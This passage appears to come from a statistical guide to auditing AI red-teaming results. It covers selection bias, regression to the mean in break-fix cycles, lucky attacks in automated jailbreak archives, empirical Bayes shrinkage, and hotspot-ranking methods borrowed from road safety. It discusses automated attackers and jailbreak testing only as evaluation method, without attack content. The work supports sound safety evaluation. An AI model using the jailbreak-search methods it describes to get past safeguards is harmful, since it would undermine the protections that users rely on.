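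The families offer a way to check for selection. If the designers did not also filter the variants for failures, a model that supplied the original failures should do better on the variants than on the seeds, and the gap would show how much its failures depended on exact wording. Kelly and colleagues also run each prompt several times, which exposes failures that happened only once. Repeated runs would be useful for new submissions too. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that Google is offering $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail. Contestants who try hundreds of prompts and submit only the few that produced failures will send in many that the model failed by chance.

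### Repeated find-and-fix cycles

Red teams often select on failure several times in a row. In 2024 Microsoft described the safety training of its small Phi-3 models as a "break-fix" cycle. A red team looked for weaknesses, the developers prepared training data to address them, and the red team tested the retrained model and started again.

Such a cycle can make the results look better with every round even if the fixes do nothing. Take the earlier example of twenty categories, each with a true failure rate of 10% and tested on fifty inputs. Suppose the team applies a useless fix to every category that scores above 10% and retests it with new inputs, repeating until no category scores above 10%. The final table will show an average failure rate of about 7.3%, because the team replaced the scores that were high by chance but kept those that were low by chance. Retesting every category in the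 last round would bring the average back to 10%.

The *GPT-5.6 System Card* describes a similar process. When someone reports a jailbreak, an input that gets around a model's safeguards, OpenAI reproduces it, applies a mitigation and tests again. The failure rate measured during reproduction is a fairer "before" score than the original report, because an attack that worked once by luck will often fail when repeated. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI retested jailbreaks found in earlier periods and also ran new rounds of automated attacks. The retests show whether earlier fixes still work, but only the new attacks can show whether the model has become harder to break in general.

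### Automated search and lucky attacks

Some automated red-teaming tools keep an archive of one attack per category. They generate many candidate attacks, try each a few times against a model, and store the highest-scoring one in each category. They replace a stored attack only when another scores higher.

With few trials per candidate, many of the stored attacks will have scored well by luck. If a tool tries fifty candidates in a category, four times each, and every candidate has a true success rate of 20%, there is about a 75% chance that at least one will succeed at least three times. The archive then lists an attack with a success rate of at least 75% that will work only one time in five. The problem gets worse as the search goes on, because a lucky score is hard to beat and the tool never checks it again. If the team runs the archive against an updated model, most of the attacks will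 seem to have stopped working. Running each stored attack again on the old model, and using only the new results as the baseline, removes this bias.

The choice of which models to write attacks against can affect a comparison even if no attack succeeded by luck. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on a fixed set of attacks that other AI models had written to get past earlier GPT models. The earlier models in the comparison did worse than Astra, which OpenAI calls "expected" for that reason. Half the attacks in each test came from an attacker model whose output OpenAI had not used in training. This tests whether Astra had merely learned to recognise attacks from its training data, but the comparison with the older models is still unfair if that attacker was also aimed at them. OpenAI's other jailbreak test is fairer in this respect because its attackers respond to whichever model they face and change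 their approach during the conversation. Astra did better than its predecessors on that test too.

How a team counts successes also matters. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 with its automated attacker, GPT-Red, it divided the number of successful attacks by the total number of attempts. Averaging over all attempts doesn't involve selecting the highest result, which may be high partly by luck.

### Why teams use hard cases anyway

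Finding rare failures in ordinary traffic takes a large sample. In the data from Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.4 Thinking gave unsafe responses about self-harm in 3.7 of every 100,000 turns of conversation, so finding a hundred such failures would take about 2.7 million responses. The same model failed on 1.3% of the selected self-harm conversations, so finding a hundred there would take only about 7,700. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says that the company's simulations cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and recommends targeted tests for rare but severe risks. Hard cases also leave room to measure improvement, whereas two models that both score 99.9% on an easy test are difficult to tell apart.

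A test set selected on failures can still compare two models fairly if neither model's failures were used to select it. Both models then face the same hard inputs, none of which was chosen because either model happened to fail on it. Comparisons within one model family still need some caution, because the older model may share more quirks with the model that supplied the failures.

A fair comparison on hard cases can also be a poor forecast of ordinary use. Williams and colleagues looked at 13 cases in which a category's failure rate in real traffic changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The Production Benchmarks predicted the direction of the change correctly in 7 cases, and the simulations did so in 12. Three of the benchmarks' six misses were in the extremism category, where every model had a perfect score and the test could not predict a direction, so the benchmarks'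 result is slightly better than it looks. A test can also show a decline that does not appear in real use. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, but OpenAI saw no increase in undesired responses when it tried the model on real users.

### A checklist for auditing a reported improvement

1. Who chose the inputs, and did an input have to make a model fail to be included?
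2. Which model and version failed? Is it the baseline, or a close relative of it?
3. Was one failure enough, or did the input have to cause failures repeatedly?
4. Does the baseline score come from the responses used for selection or from new ones?
5. Did the team run both models at the same time, with the same inputs, settings and judge?
6. Did it retest every category, including those that had looked good?
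7. Is there a result on inputs that nobody selected on failure, and does it show a similar improvement?

If the baseline model supplied the failures and its score comes from those same responses, the before-after difference cannot be used to measure the effect of the fix. If the documents don't answer question 2 or 4, the size of the improvement is uncertain even when its direction is clear.

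## Estimating each category's failure rate with empirical Bayes

The earlier examples assumed a known spread of true failure rates. Empirical Bayes estimates that spread from a single round of test results, then uses it to calculate how far to shrink each category's observed rate towards the average. The textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes* traces the name to Herbert Robbins in 1956 and explains that the method works best on large collections of similar cases, because the other cases supply the background information that a Bayesian analysis would otherwise have to assume.

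### The procedure on eight categories

Suppose a red team tries 40 independent inputs in each of eight categories and records 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 12 failures.

1. Record each category's failures and exposure, using the effective sample size if the test repeats prompts. Here the exposure is 40 per category and 320 in total.
2. Estimate the average rate. There are 36 failures in 320 inputs, or 11.25%.
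3. Calculate the variance of the observed rates. The squared distances from the average, added up and divided by seven (one less than the number of categories), give 0.0073.
4. Calculate the variance that chance alone would produce. For a rate of 11.25% and 40 inputs, it is 0.1125 × 0.8875 / 40, or 0.0025.
5. Subtract the chance variance from the observed variance. The remaining 0.0048 is the estimated variance of the true rates, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about seven percentage points. If the result is negative, set it to zero.
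6. Divide the variance of the true rates by the observed variance. The result, 0.66, is the weight on each category's own data.
7. Shrink each rate. For the worst category, the estimate is 11.25% + 0.66 × (30% − 11.25%), or 23.6%.
8. Attach an interval. With 40 inputs, a weight of 0.66 corresponds to a + b = 20.7 in the beta formula, so the fitted distribution of true rates is roughly Beta(2.3, 18.4). Adding the worst category's 12 failures and 28 successes gives Beta(14.3, 46.4), which has 95% of its probability between 14% and 35%.

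| Failures in 40 inputs | Observed rate | Estimated true rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 5.5% | 1% to 12% |
| 2 | 5.0% | 7.1% | 2% to 15% |
| 3 (two categories) | 7.5% | 8.8% | 3% to 17% |
| 4 | 10.0% | 10.4% | 4% to 19% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 12.1% | 5% to 21% |
| 6 | 15.0% | 13.7% | 6% to 23% |
| 12 | 30.0% | 23.6% | 14% to 35% |

If the team changes nothing and tries 40 new inputs in the worst category, it should expect between nine and ten failures instead of twelve. A team that used 30% as its baseline would report a 21% improvement. The intervals in the table are for true rates, and a single retest would vary more, with a standard deviation of almost nine percentage points around 23.6%.

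The method also makes the estimate more precise. A standard 95% confidence interval for the worst category's true failure rate, based only on its own 40 inputs, runs from 18% to 45%, a width of 27 points. The interval in the table is 21 points wide because it also uses data from the other seven categories.

When categories have different numbers of inputs, each gets its own weight, n/(n + a + b), and step 4 uses the average of the chance variances. Step 4 is slightly approximate because it calculates the chance variance as if every category had the average failure rate. An exact version raises the weight to 0.68 and the worst category's estimate to 23.9%.

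### The road version

British researchers introduced empirical Bayes to road safety in 1981, according to lecture slides by Lord (2021), and Ezra Hauer refined it over the following decade. Hauer, Harwood and colleagues argued in *Estimating Safety by the Empirical Bayes Method* (2002) that it should become standard professional practice. Elvik (2007) called it the state of the art for managing blackspots, though few European countries used it at the time.

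An engineer has two clues to how dangerous a site is, as Hauer (1990), in *Empirical Bayes Approach to the Estimation of "Unsafety"*, explains. One is the site's accident record, and the other is what is known about sites with similar traits, such as traffic volume and layout. The usual model for combining them assumes that a site with a long-run average of m crashes has a count that follows the Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare, independent events. Similar sites have different values of m, which follow a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive numbers. Together, the two assumptions give a negative binomial distribution of counts, with

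variance of counts = μ + μ²/φ.

Here μ is the average of m over similar sites. The first term is the chance variance, and the second is the variance of the true averages, so an engineer can estimate the second by subtraction, as in step 5. The number φ is called the overdispersion parameter, although a larger φ means that the sites are more alike.

The estimate for a site with y recorded crashes is then

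expected crashes = w × μ + (1 − w) × y, with w = 1 / (1 + μ/φ).

In this formula w is the weight on the prediction, while the 0.66 above was the weight on a category's own data. *Beyond Empirical Bayes* (2026), a study of Ohio's roads, gives the example of a mile of rural road with four predicted crashes a year, twelve recorded and φ = 5. The weight on the prediction is 5/9, and the estimate is about 7.5 crashes. If the record covers several years, μ is the prediction for the whole period, so a longer record shifts weight from the prediction to the site's own count.

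The prediction μ comes from a safety performance function, an equation that analysts fit to data from many sites. In its simplest form it is

μ = α × (traffic volume)^β.

In one of Hauer's examples, a railway crossing with only a warning sign carries two trains and 550 cars a day and had two accidents in five years. The fitted equation predicts 0.12 accidents in that time for such a crossing, with a variance of 0.0275 between crossings. The weight w on the prediction is 0.81, so the estimate is 0.48 accidents, less than a quarter of the recorded number. Hauer's formula for the variance of the estimate simplifies to (1 − w) times the estimate, so the standard deviation is 0.30, compared with 1.4 for the raw count of two.

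Red teams should normally use the beta formula instead, because a category cannot have more failures than attempts. When failures are rare, the two models give nearly the same estimate.

### Predicting a category's rate from its features

In the eight-category example, every rate moves towards the same 11.25%. A red team could use the equivalent of a safety performance function to give each category its own target. One natural choice is logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of failure, log(p/(1 − p)), from features of the inputs:

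log-odds of failure = β₀ + β₁ × (role-play) + β₂ × (language other than English) + β₃ × (number of turns).

The first two features are 1 if they apply to an input and 0 otherwise. A turn is one message from the user. These features are examples, and a team would have to check which ones predict failures in its own data.

Suppose the regression predicts a 20% failure rate for multi-turn role-play and 8% for single direct requests, and each prediction carries as much weight as 40 inputs (a + b = 40). A category with 12 failures in 40 inputs would have an estimated true rate of 25% if it consisted of role-play, but 19% if it consisted of direct requests. The second estimate is lower because 12 failures are more likely to be bad luck when similar inputs seldom cause failures.

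If each category mixes several attack styles and languages, the team can fit a regression with three predictors to all 320 individual inputs. Fitting it to the eight category averages would be nearly useless.

Road engineers also have to estimate how crashes increase with traffic. In Ohio the exponent β was between 0.49 and 0.70, depending on the type of road, so a road with twice the traffic had only 40% to 62% more crashes. A red team can skip this step, because doubling the independent inputs doubles the expected number of failures, but it still needs to check its predictions against the data. In *Beyond Empirical Bayes*, a standard model with a single exponent predicted about 1.4 to 1.6 times the observed number of crashes on the busiest and longest road sections. Shrinking an estimate towards such a prediction can be worse than shrinking it towards a plain average.

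### Robbins's rule

Robbins found a way to forecast later counts without fitting a distribution of true rates at all. The 1983 study of Ontario's highways used his rule in this form:

expected later accidents at sites with k or more = earlier accidents at sites with k + 1 or more.

The proof takes a few lines. If a site has a long-run average of m accidents, the Poisson probability of exactly j accidents is P(j) = e^(−m) × m^j / j!. Multiplying by j cancels one factor in j!, so

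j × P(j) = m × P(j − 1).

Summing both sides over j = k + 1, k + 2 and so on turns the left side into the number of earlier accidents the site should contribute to the group with k + 1 or more. The right side becomes m times the probability that the site had k or more. Since the site should have m accidents in the next period whatever its earlier count, this is also the number of later accidents it should contribute to the group with k or more. The two sides are equal for every m, so the totals are equal for any mixture of safe and dangerous sites.

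Of the 142 Ontario sections with seven or more accidents in the first year, 80 had eight or more, and those 80 had 830 accidents in total. The rule therefore forecasts 830 accidents on all 142 sections in the second year, a fall of 34%. The recorded number was 907, a fall of 28%. Adjusting for the slight rise in accidents across the network brings the forecast to 876. For the larger group of sections with three or more accidents, the unadjusted forecast was 4,130 and the recorded number was 4,110.

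The rule needs a large data set, especially for forecasts at the highest counts. *Empirical Bayes* takes the version of the rule for sites with exactly k events and applies it to a year of car insurance claims from 9,461 policyholders. Four people had made five claims and four had made six, so the formula predicts that someone who had made five will make 6 × 4/4 = 6 claims the next year. A fitted gamma distribution predicts 1.34, which is far more plausible.

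The rule does not work for the eight broad red-team categories. No category had 13 or more failures, so its forecast for the category with 12 is zero. The rule also relies on the Poisson distribution, which is a poor approximation when a category fails 30% of the time. It would better suit a team with hundreds of narrow categories and rare failures.

### Few categories and exceptional categories

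The fitted spread is also unreliable with only eight categories. If the observed rates were normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval for the weight would run from 0.22 to 0.92, and the worst category's estimate could be from 15% to 28%. The table's interval omits this uncertainty because it treats the weight of 0.66 as exact.

Lord also objects that the method normally uses the same data twice. The worst category helps to determine the average and the spread, and the method then uses both to adjust that category. One road section among thousands makes little difference to the fit, but the worst of eight categories can determine the result.

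The other seven categories have 24 failures in 280 inputs, or 8.6%, and their rates vary slightly less than chance alone would produce. All the evidence that true rates differ therefore comes from the worst category. Two explanations are plausible. The seven categories may share a true rate of about 8.6%. A category with that rate would show 12 or more failures only about once in 11,000 tests, so the worst category would be a special case, with a true rate probably close to 30%. Alternatively, all eight true rates may come from the fitted beta distribution. About a quarter of tests would then include a category with 12 or more failures, so the result would not be unusual, and 23.6% would be the better estimate of the worst category's true rate.

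Eight categories are too few to settle which explanation is right. A team could assume a distribution with heavier tails, such as Student's t, which shrinks the estimates for ordinary categories toward the mean but barely moves the estimate for an extreme one. However, eight categories are also too few to check that assumption. Testing more inputs in the worst category would help more, as long as the team estimates the rate from the new results and does not stop testing as soon as it gets the answer it expected.

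### Categories that are not comparable

Shrinkage makes sense only if the other categories are informative about the one in question. Hauer illustrates the difficulty of choosing a comparison group with an Ontario driver named Smith. If we know only that Smith is a licensed driver, the best estimate is 0.061 accidents a year, the average for all drivers in the province. The average is 0.084 for drivers aged 22 and 0.115 for men of that age. Each figure is a reasonable estimate given what it takes into account, and Hauer concludes that the choice of group always involves some judgement.

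A red team faces the same choice. If it tests requests for spam and requests for nerve agents, it may have trained the model much harder on the second kind, and their average failure rate would then be a poor estimate for either. Before looking at the results, the team can ask whether there is a reason to expect one category to fail more than another. If there is, it can add that reason as a predictor or shrink the two kinds of category towards separate averages. But smaller comparison groups make the spread of failure rates harder to estimate. Hauer found that even among more than 200,000 American railway crossings, few matched any one crossing exactly, and so recommended a regression model.

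Shrinkage also does not correct a judge's repeated errors, and more testing only narrows the interval around the wrong number. *LLM judges on trial*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, presents a statistical framework that assesses the reliability of automated judges and addresses the main research question in the same analysis.

### Full Bayesian models

Empirical Bayes estimates the average and the spread, then treats both as if they were known exactly. Carriquiry and Pawlovich (2004), in *From Empirical Bayes to Full Bayes*, argue that empirical Bayes often makes estimates for single sites look more precise than they are. A full Bayesian model avoids this by giving the average and the spread each a probability distribution and averaging a category's estimate over all their plausible values, so the interval includes the uncertainty about both.

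Carriquiry and Pawlovich's example uses two years of simulated crashes at 20 junctions, half of them with traffic signals. Two of the junctions without signals averaged 1.66 and 0.41 crashes per 1,000 daily vehicles, and the model estimated their underlying rates at 1.10 and 0.93. The 95% interval for the junction with the lower average ran from 0.60 to 1.22, so the data were too sparse to show which of the two was more dangerous. The model estimated the effect of signals in the same calculation, without a separate safety performance function, and Carriquiry and Pawlovich expect this to save highway agencies money.

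A full Bayesian model requires starting distributions, called priors, for the average and the spread. Carriquiry and Pawlovich report that the choice of priors often has little effect when there are data on many sites over several years. With only eight categories, it can have a large effect, so a team should try several priors and report how much the estimates change.

Theory also suggests that full Bayesian estimates are less sensitive than empirical Bayes estimates to small errors in the fitted spread. *Bayes Estimators with Performance Comparable to Empirical Bayes Estimators* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a Bayesian estimator for linear regression that is as accurate as the empirical Bayes one, to the order of approximation used. A small error in the fitted parameters can change the empirical Bayes estimate in proportion to the error, but changes the Bayesian estimate only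 in proportion to the error's square. This result may not apply directly to failure counts.

*Beyond Empirical Bayes* shows what can go wrong when analysts estimate one part of a model and hold it fixed while fitting the rest. Ohio has traffic counts for only 31% of its 408,304 road sections. In a simulation with a similar gap, a two-stage method filled in the missing traffic volumes and then fitted the crash model. It estimated the traffic exponent at 0.39, with a narrow interval that excluded the true value of 0.70. A model that estimated everything together gave 0.70.

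The joint model was too slow to run on all of Ohio's roads, so the study used a sample of about 120,000 sections. A typical red-team data set is far smaller, so computing time should rarely be an obstacle. Lord writes that full Bayesian methods have largely replaced empirical Bayes outside road safety, although the textbook chapter describes growing use of empirical Bayes on large scientific data sets. *Beyond Empirical Bayes* still recommends empirical Bayes when its assumptions hold and a single number is enough, because an engineer can do it in a spreadsheet. The eight-step procedure can also be done in a spreadsheet.

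### Hierarchical models in AI evaluation

Machine-learning researchers have used related models for at least a decade. In *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016) compared pairs of classifiers, programs that sort items into classes, on many data sets at once. Analysing the data sets jointly gave smaller errors than the usual method of averaging each one's results separately.

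The most developed version for language models is the AI Security Institute's HiBayES (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a family of full Bayesian models for test results with several levels, such as repeated attempts at a question, questions within a benchmark and benchmarks within a subject. Partial pooling shrinks the estimates at each level towards the level above. The institute also offers HiBayES software that analyses logs from Inspect, its testing tool.

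Their examples are tests of ability, not red-teaming, and two of them had little to gain from shrinkage. One example compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o on four benchmarks with between 257 and 3,498 questions each. The differences estimated with the statistical model were similar to those from ordinary significance tests, as expected with so much data, and the model's main advantage was a clearer account of the uncertainty.

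The third example is closer to red-teaming. Four models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, with about ten attempts per task. Most tasks had a success rate of either 0% or 100%, much like harmful prompts that a model always or never refuses. According to the AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* summary, a beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate, fitted the results better than a binomial model. A red team could likewise give each prompt its own failure rate, and would then not need to calculate an effective sample size separately.

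A team that borrows such a model should check its priors before using them. To compare coding with reasoning, Luettgau and colleagues use a prior under which the spread between subjects is probably less than 0.1 on the log-odds scale. They had more than 1,000 questions in each subject, so the data easily outweighed this prior. But the spread in the eight-category example is about 0.7, and 40 inputs per category would be too few to overcome the prior, so the model would pull the worst category most of the way to the average. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating results from a prior before using it, which would reveal the problem.

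Their rule for comparing intervals treats two models as different if their 95% intervals do not overlap and as equivalent if one interval lies entirely inside the other. The test for difference is too strict. In the eight-category table, the worst category's interval overlaps those of the categories with three failures, yet under the fitted distribution there is about a 99% chance that its true rate is higher than that of either one. The test for equivalence is too lenient, because a category with very few inputs has an interval so wide that it can contain almost any other. An interval for the difference between the two rates avoids both problems.

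*Don't Pass@k* (2025) also requires intervals not to overlap before declaring a difference. Red teams can use its Bayesian method for results with more than two grades. A team that distinguishes refusal, partial compliance and full compliance could give each grade a score and calculate an average with an interval, without deciding whether partial compliance counts as a failure.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents a software package for small AI evaluations, takes a frequentist rather than a Bayesian approach, meaning one that does not assign prior probabilities to true rates. It concedes that one of its recommendations for confidence intervals is evidence for Bayesian methods. It also says that the choice between the two approaches matters much less than the common practice of reporting scores with no measure of uncertainty.

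## Ranking categories by how much attention they need

Empirical Bayes improves the estimate for each category, but a team that cannot work on everything still has to decide which categories to work on first. A category may deserve attention because it fails often, because it fails more than similar categories do, or because its failures are serious. Each reason leads to a different ranking rule, and these rules can produce different rankings from the same data.

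### Seven rules and what they reward

The table applies seven rules to four invented categories. The predicted rates come from similar categories, and each counts as much as 40 inputs. The team judges a failure in D to be three times as serious as a failure elsewhere. Bold marks the category each rule ranks first.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 400 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Rate predicted from similar categories | 12% | 10% | 20% | 8% |
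| Failure count | **48** | 4 | 25 | 20 |
| Raw failure rate | 12% | **40%** | 25% | 20% |
| Lower 95% confidence bound | 9.2% | 16.8% | **17.5%** | 13.3% |
| Empirical Bayes rate | 12.0% | 16.0% | **23.6%** | 16.6% |
| Excess over prediction (points) | 0.0 | 6.0 | 3.6 | **8.6** |
| Severity-weighted empirical Bayes rate | 12.0 | 16.0 | 23.6 | **49.7** |
| Chance of having the highest true rate | under 1% | 11% | **83%** | 6% |

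Ranking by failure count puts heavily tested categories higher. A comes first because the team tried 400 inputs in it, although its failure rate is the lowest of the four. Ranking by raw failure rate tends to put categories with few inputs at the top or bottom, because a few results can change their rates a lot. B's 40% rate comes from only four failures.

A lower confidence bound favours categories that the team can be fairly sure are bad, so it tends to pass over those with little data. An upper bound would favour B, so it is more useful for deciding where to test than what to fix. Road engineers use a different confidence rule, flagging a site if its crash count exceeds the average for comparison sites by a set number of standard deviations.

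The empirical Bayes rate is the failure rate to expect on a retest. Ranking categories by it gives a different order from ranking by the raw rate only when the categories have different numbers of inputs or the team shrinks them towards different predicted rates.

The excess over what similar sites show is known in road safety as the potential for safety improvement. In the notation used earlier for roads, with w the weight on the prediction,

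excess = expected − predicted = (1 − w) × (observed − predicted).

*High Risk Crash Analysis* (Washington and Cheng, 2005), a study for Arizona's transport department, gives the example of a two-kilometre road with ten crashes in a year, where similar roads average 4.32. The empirical Bayes estimate gives that average a weight of 0.599 and comes to 6.60 crashes, an excess of 2.28 over similar roads. With 29 crashes in three years, the excess rises to 3.57 a year, because a longer record makes it less likely that the gap is luck.

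The argument for this rule is that repairing a site can remove only the crashes it has beyond the number at similar sites. In the table, D fails about twice as often as its features predict, which suggests a specific fault. C has a higher rate, but similar categories share most of it, so a fix for the whole group may make more sense than a fix for C alone. A high predicted rate therefore raises a category's rank on the empirical Bayes list but lowers it on the excess list.

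Severity weights combine different harms into one number. Washington and Cheng describe a scheme from 1975 that gave fatal and serious-injury crashes a weight of 9.5 and lesser injuries 3.5. The weights are value judgements. A few heavily weighted failures can make a ranking very noisy, and a red team can reduce this noise by shrinking the failure rates before it applies the weights, as in the table.

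A team estimates the probability that a category is among the worst k by drawing a possible true rate for each category from its estimated distribution, ranking the draws, and repeating this thousands of times. The probability is the share of repetitions in which the category is among the worst k. With k = 1, B ranks above D even though B's estimated rate is slightly lower, because so little is known about B that its true rate could be very high.

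### A simulation in which the dangerous sites were known

Nobody knows the true crash rates of real roads, so Washington and Cheng simulated them. They fitted gamma distributions to crash counts at junctions in six Arizona counties, then used each distribution to generate true averages for 1,000 imaginary sites. They drew 30 random yearly counts for each site. They defined the sites with the highest true averages as dangerous and checked how well three rules identified them from a single year of data.

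The simple ranking and empirical Bayes lists were each as long as the number of truly dangerous sites, so every safe site on a list took the place of a dangerous one. The table gives the share of each list that was wrong, as a range over three distribution shapes.

| Sites defined as dangerous | Spread of true averages | Simple ranking | Empirical Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | Wide | 19–25% | 10–16% |
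| Worst 10% | Narrow | 32–59% | 22–48% |
| Worst 1% | Wide | 25–37% | 12–23% |
| Worst 1% | Narrow | 54–80% | 38–72% |

The confidence-interval rule produces lists of varying length, and some of its reported false-positive rates are over 1,000%, so its total error rate is a better guide. For the worst 10% with a wide spread, the rule misclassified 4.1% to 5.2% of all sites, compared with 3.8% to 4.9% for simple ranking and 2.0% to 3.1% for empirical Bayes.

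Every rule performed better with three years of data. Again with a wide spread, the share of wrong sites on the worst-10% list fell to 12–18% for simple ranking and 6–15% for empirical Bayes.

These results overstate how well empirical Bayes is likely to work in practice. All the sites had records of the same length, so shrinking them towards a common average would have left the order unchanged and produced the same errors as simple ranking. The improvement came from assuming that an analyst could predict crashes accurately from a site's features. To represent this, Washington and Cheng used each site's average over the other simulated years as its prediction. In one of their examples, that average received 71% of the weight. A real agency has no such average, and a red team has no equivalent. The error rates are therefore closer to a best case, and a team with a poor regression model should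 expect a smaller improvement.

Errors in a model's predictions can make plain counts the better way to rank. *Comparative Evaluation of Crash Hotspot Identification Methods* (Khattak, De Backer and colleagues, 2024) reports that plain crash counts did better than model predictions in an earlier simulation by Maher and Mountain, because the predictions could be inaccurate.

### Three tests for real data

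When the true risks are unknown, researchers test a selection rule by comparing what it picks in one period with what happens in the next. Washington and Cheng illustrate these tests with 20 Arizona road sections, using crashes in 2000 to pick the worst two and crashes in 2001 and 2002 to check the choice.

The site consistency test counts later crashes at the selected sites. A higher count is better because it means the selected sites stayed dangerous. Ranking by crash count selected sections 19 and 20, which had 60 crashes in the next two years. Empirical Bayes selected 18 and 20, which had 63, and the excess rule selected 16 and 20, which had 47.

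The method consistency test applies the same rule to both periods and counts the sites that appear on both lists. For each of the three rules, one section appeared on both lists.

The total rank differences test adds up how many places each site selected in the first period moves by the second, and a lower score is better. The crash-count rule scored 1, because section 19 moved one place and section 20 did not move. Empirical Bayes scored 3 and the excess rule scored 6.

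Twenty sections are far too few for choosing between rules, but Washington and Cheng also ran the tests on almost 3,000 sections of Arizona highway. They picked the worst 10%, about 298 sections, within nine classes of road.

| Rule | Later crashes at selected sections | Selected in both periods | Average change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical Bayes | 9,603 | 167 | 60 places |
| Crashes per kilometre | 9,611 | 148 | 99 places |
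| Excess over prediction | 8,450 | 139 | 109 places |
| Crashes per vehicle-kilometre | 7,556 | 131 | 117 places |

Empirical Bayes gave by far the most stable ranking, but the sections it picked later had no more crashes than those picked by a plain count. The two lists shared 246 sections, so they differed in only about one section in six.

Washington and Cheng also treated each section's three-year average as its true crash level and counted errors over both periods. The plain count wrongly flagged 152 sections, empirical Bayes 153, the excess rule 226 and the crash rate 333. This comparison favours the plain count, since the assumed true level is itself an average of plain counts and includes the years used for selection.

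### Other comparisons

*A comparative analysis of hotspot identification methods* (Montella, 2010) compared seven rules on five years of crashes on the A16 motorway in Italy. Empirical Bayes did best, and slightly better with all crashes than with severe ones only. Plain counts did better than crash rates. The excess and severity-weighted rules were largely inconsistent, and a rule based on the proportions of different crash types came last in every test.

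A smaller Australian study, *Comparison of common methods for determining hazardous locations for improving road safety* (Al-Marafi and Somasundaraswaran, 2024), ranked the methods in a similar order. It used 301 serious crashes on 80 road segments in Toowoomba, split into two three-year periods, and combined the three tests into a score out of 100. For the worst 10% of segments, empirical Bayes scored 99.2, crash counts 95.1, the excess rule 71.8 and crash rates 51.7.

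The scores look more precise than they are, because the worst 10% is only eight segments. Empirical Bayes and crash counts each picked two segments in both periods, while the other two rules each picked one. That difference of one segment accounts for almost 17 points of the combined score. Two random lists of eight would share 0.8 segments on average, so none of the rules clearly beat chance on this test. For the worst 15%, or twelve segments, crash counts picked five segments in both periods and empirical Bayes picked four.

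Khattak and colleagues had far more data, from 2,467 road segments in Antwerp. They fitted two types of crash model to three-quarters of the segments and used the rest to compare empirical Bayes with the excess rule over three two-year periods. With the model that generally did better, empirical Bayes selected an average of 49 of its roughly 62 worst segments again in a later period, and the excess rule selected 36 again. The segments that empirical Bayes selected also had more later crashes, 520 compared with 477. In one of a few exceptions, which used the other model, the 2.5% of segments that the excess rule ranked worst had more later injury crashes than those that empirical Bayes ranked worst, 82 compared with 64.

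A full Bayesian model may do better still. *Comparative Analysis of Empirical Bayes and Bayesian Hierarchical Models in Hotspot Identification* compared such a model with empirical Bayes and crash rates at road intersections, and the full model performed best on most of the tests. But Khattak and colleagues cite another comparison in which the full model and empirical Bayes gave similar results, and the researchers preferred empirical Bayes because it needed less computing.

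The road evidence against rates applies only partly to red-teaming. Ranking by crash rate gives quiet roads too much priority because crashes often rise more slowly than traffic. Test inputs do not have this problem. Ranking by raw failure rate still gives too much priority to categories with few inputs, but if every category has the same number of inputs, counts and rates give the same order.

### Does consistency reward the wrong thing?

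A ranking can be perfectly consistent and still be useless. A red team that listed its categories alphabetically would get the same list every time. Ranking roads by traffic volume alone would also give almost the same list in every period, and it would do well on the site consistency test because busy roads have more crashes.

This affects the comparison between empirical Bayes and the excess rule. Both use a prediction based on traffic and other features, which barely change from one period to the next. Empirical Bayes includes that stable prediction in its score, while the excess rule subtracts it and ranks what remains, which is much noisier. The Arizona study used equations fitted to crashes in 2000 to make the predictions for both periods, so some of the stability came from reusing the same equations.

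A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose three things contribute equally to the variance of observed failure rates: the predictions from similar categories, real differences that the predictions miss, and chance. The correlations are then:

| Ranking by | Correlation between two tests | Correlation with the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Empirical Bayes rate | 0.83 | 0.87 |
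| Raw rate | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Excess over prediction | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The prediction alone is perfectly consistent, but it tracks the true rate less closely than either empirical Bayes or the raw rate does. The excess rule comes last in both columns, but it isn't designed to estimate the true rate. Its correlation with the true excess is 0.71.

Defenders of the tests can reply that site consistency checks a list against new crashes, so an alphabetical list would fail it. Empirical Bayes also did well in the simulation, where the truth was known, though this depended on good predictions. Montella provides some practical evidence that the method finds real problems: engineers could identify suitable repairs at every site it selected on the Italian motorway.

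These replies justify using empirical Bayes to find where failures are most frequent, but they do not show that it is better than the excess rule at finding faults specific to one category. In Arizona, the excess rule made more mistakes than empirical Bayes, but they were smaller. For the worst-10% list, the sites it misclassified were on average 5.6 crashes from the cut-off, compared with 7.7 for empirical Bayes. A fair test of the excess rule would check whether the categories it selects still exceed their predictions in new data.

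### Running the tests on red-team data

A red team does not need to wait for a second period, because it can split one test into two.

1. Divide each category's inputs at random into two halves. Keep repeated responses to a prompt, and near-duplicate prompts, in the same half.
2. Apply each rule to the first half and list the worst k categories. Estimate any averages, spreads or regressions from this half alone.
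3. For site consistency, calculate the average failure rate of the listed categories in the second half, giving each category equal weight.
4. For method consistency, apply the same rule to the second half and count the categories on both lists. With m categories in total, two random lists would have k²/m in common on average.
5. For rank differences, add up the number of places each category on the first list moves in the second half.
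6. Swap the halves, repeat the whole procedure with several hundred random splits, and average the results.

Step 3 uses failure rates because failure counts also depend on how many inputs each category has. If one category has 400 inputs and the others have 50, it will probably have the most failures in both halves, whatever its true failure rate. Step 2 matters because a regression fitted to all the data would pass information from the second half to the first and make empirical Bayes look better than it is.

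Each half has less data than the full test, so the results understate how stable the full ranking is. The split also cannot reveal a judge's repeated errors, because they affect both halves and make every rule look consistent.

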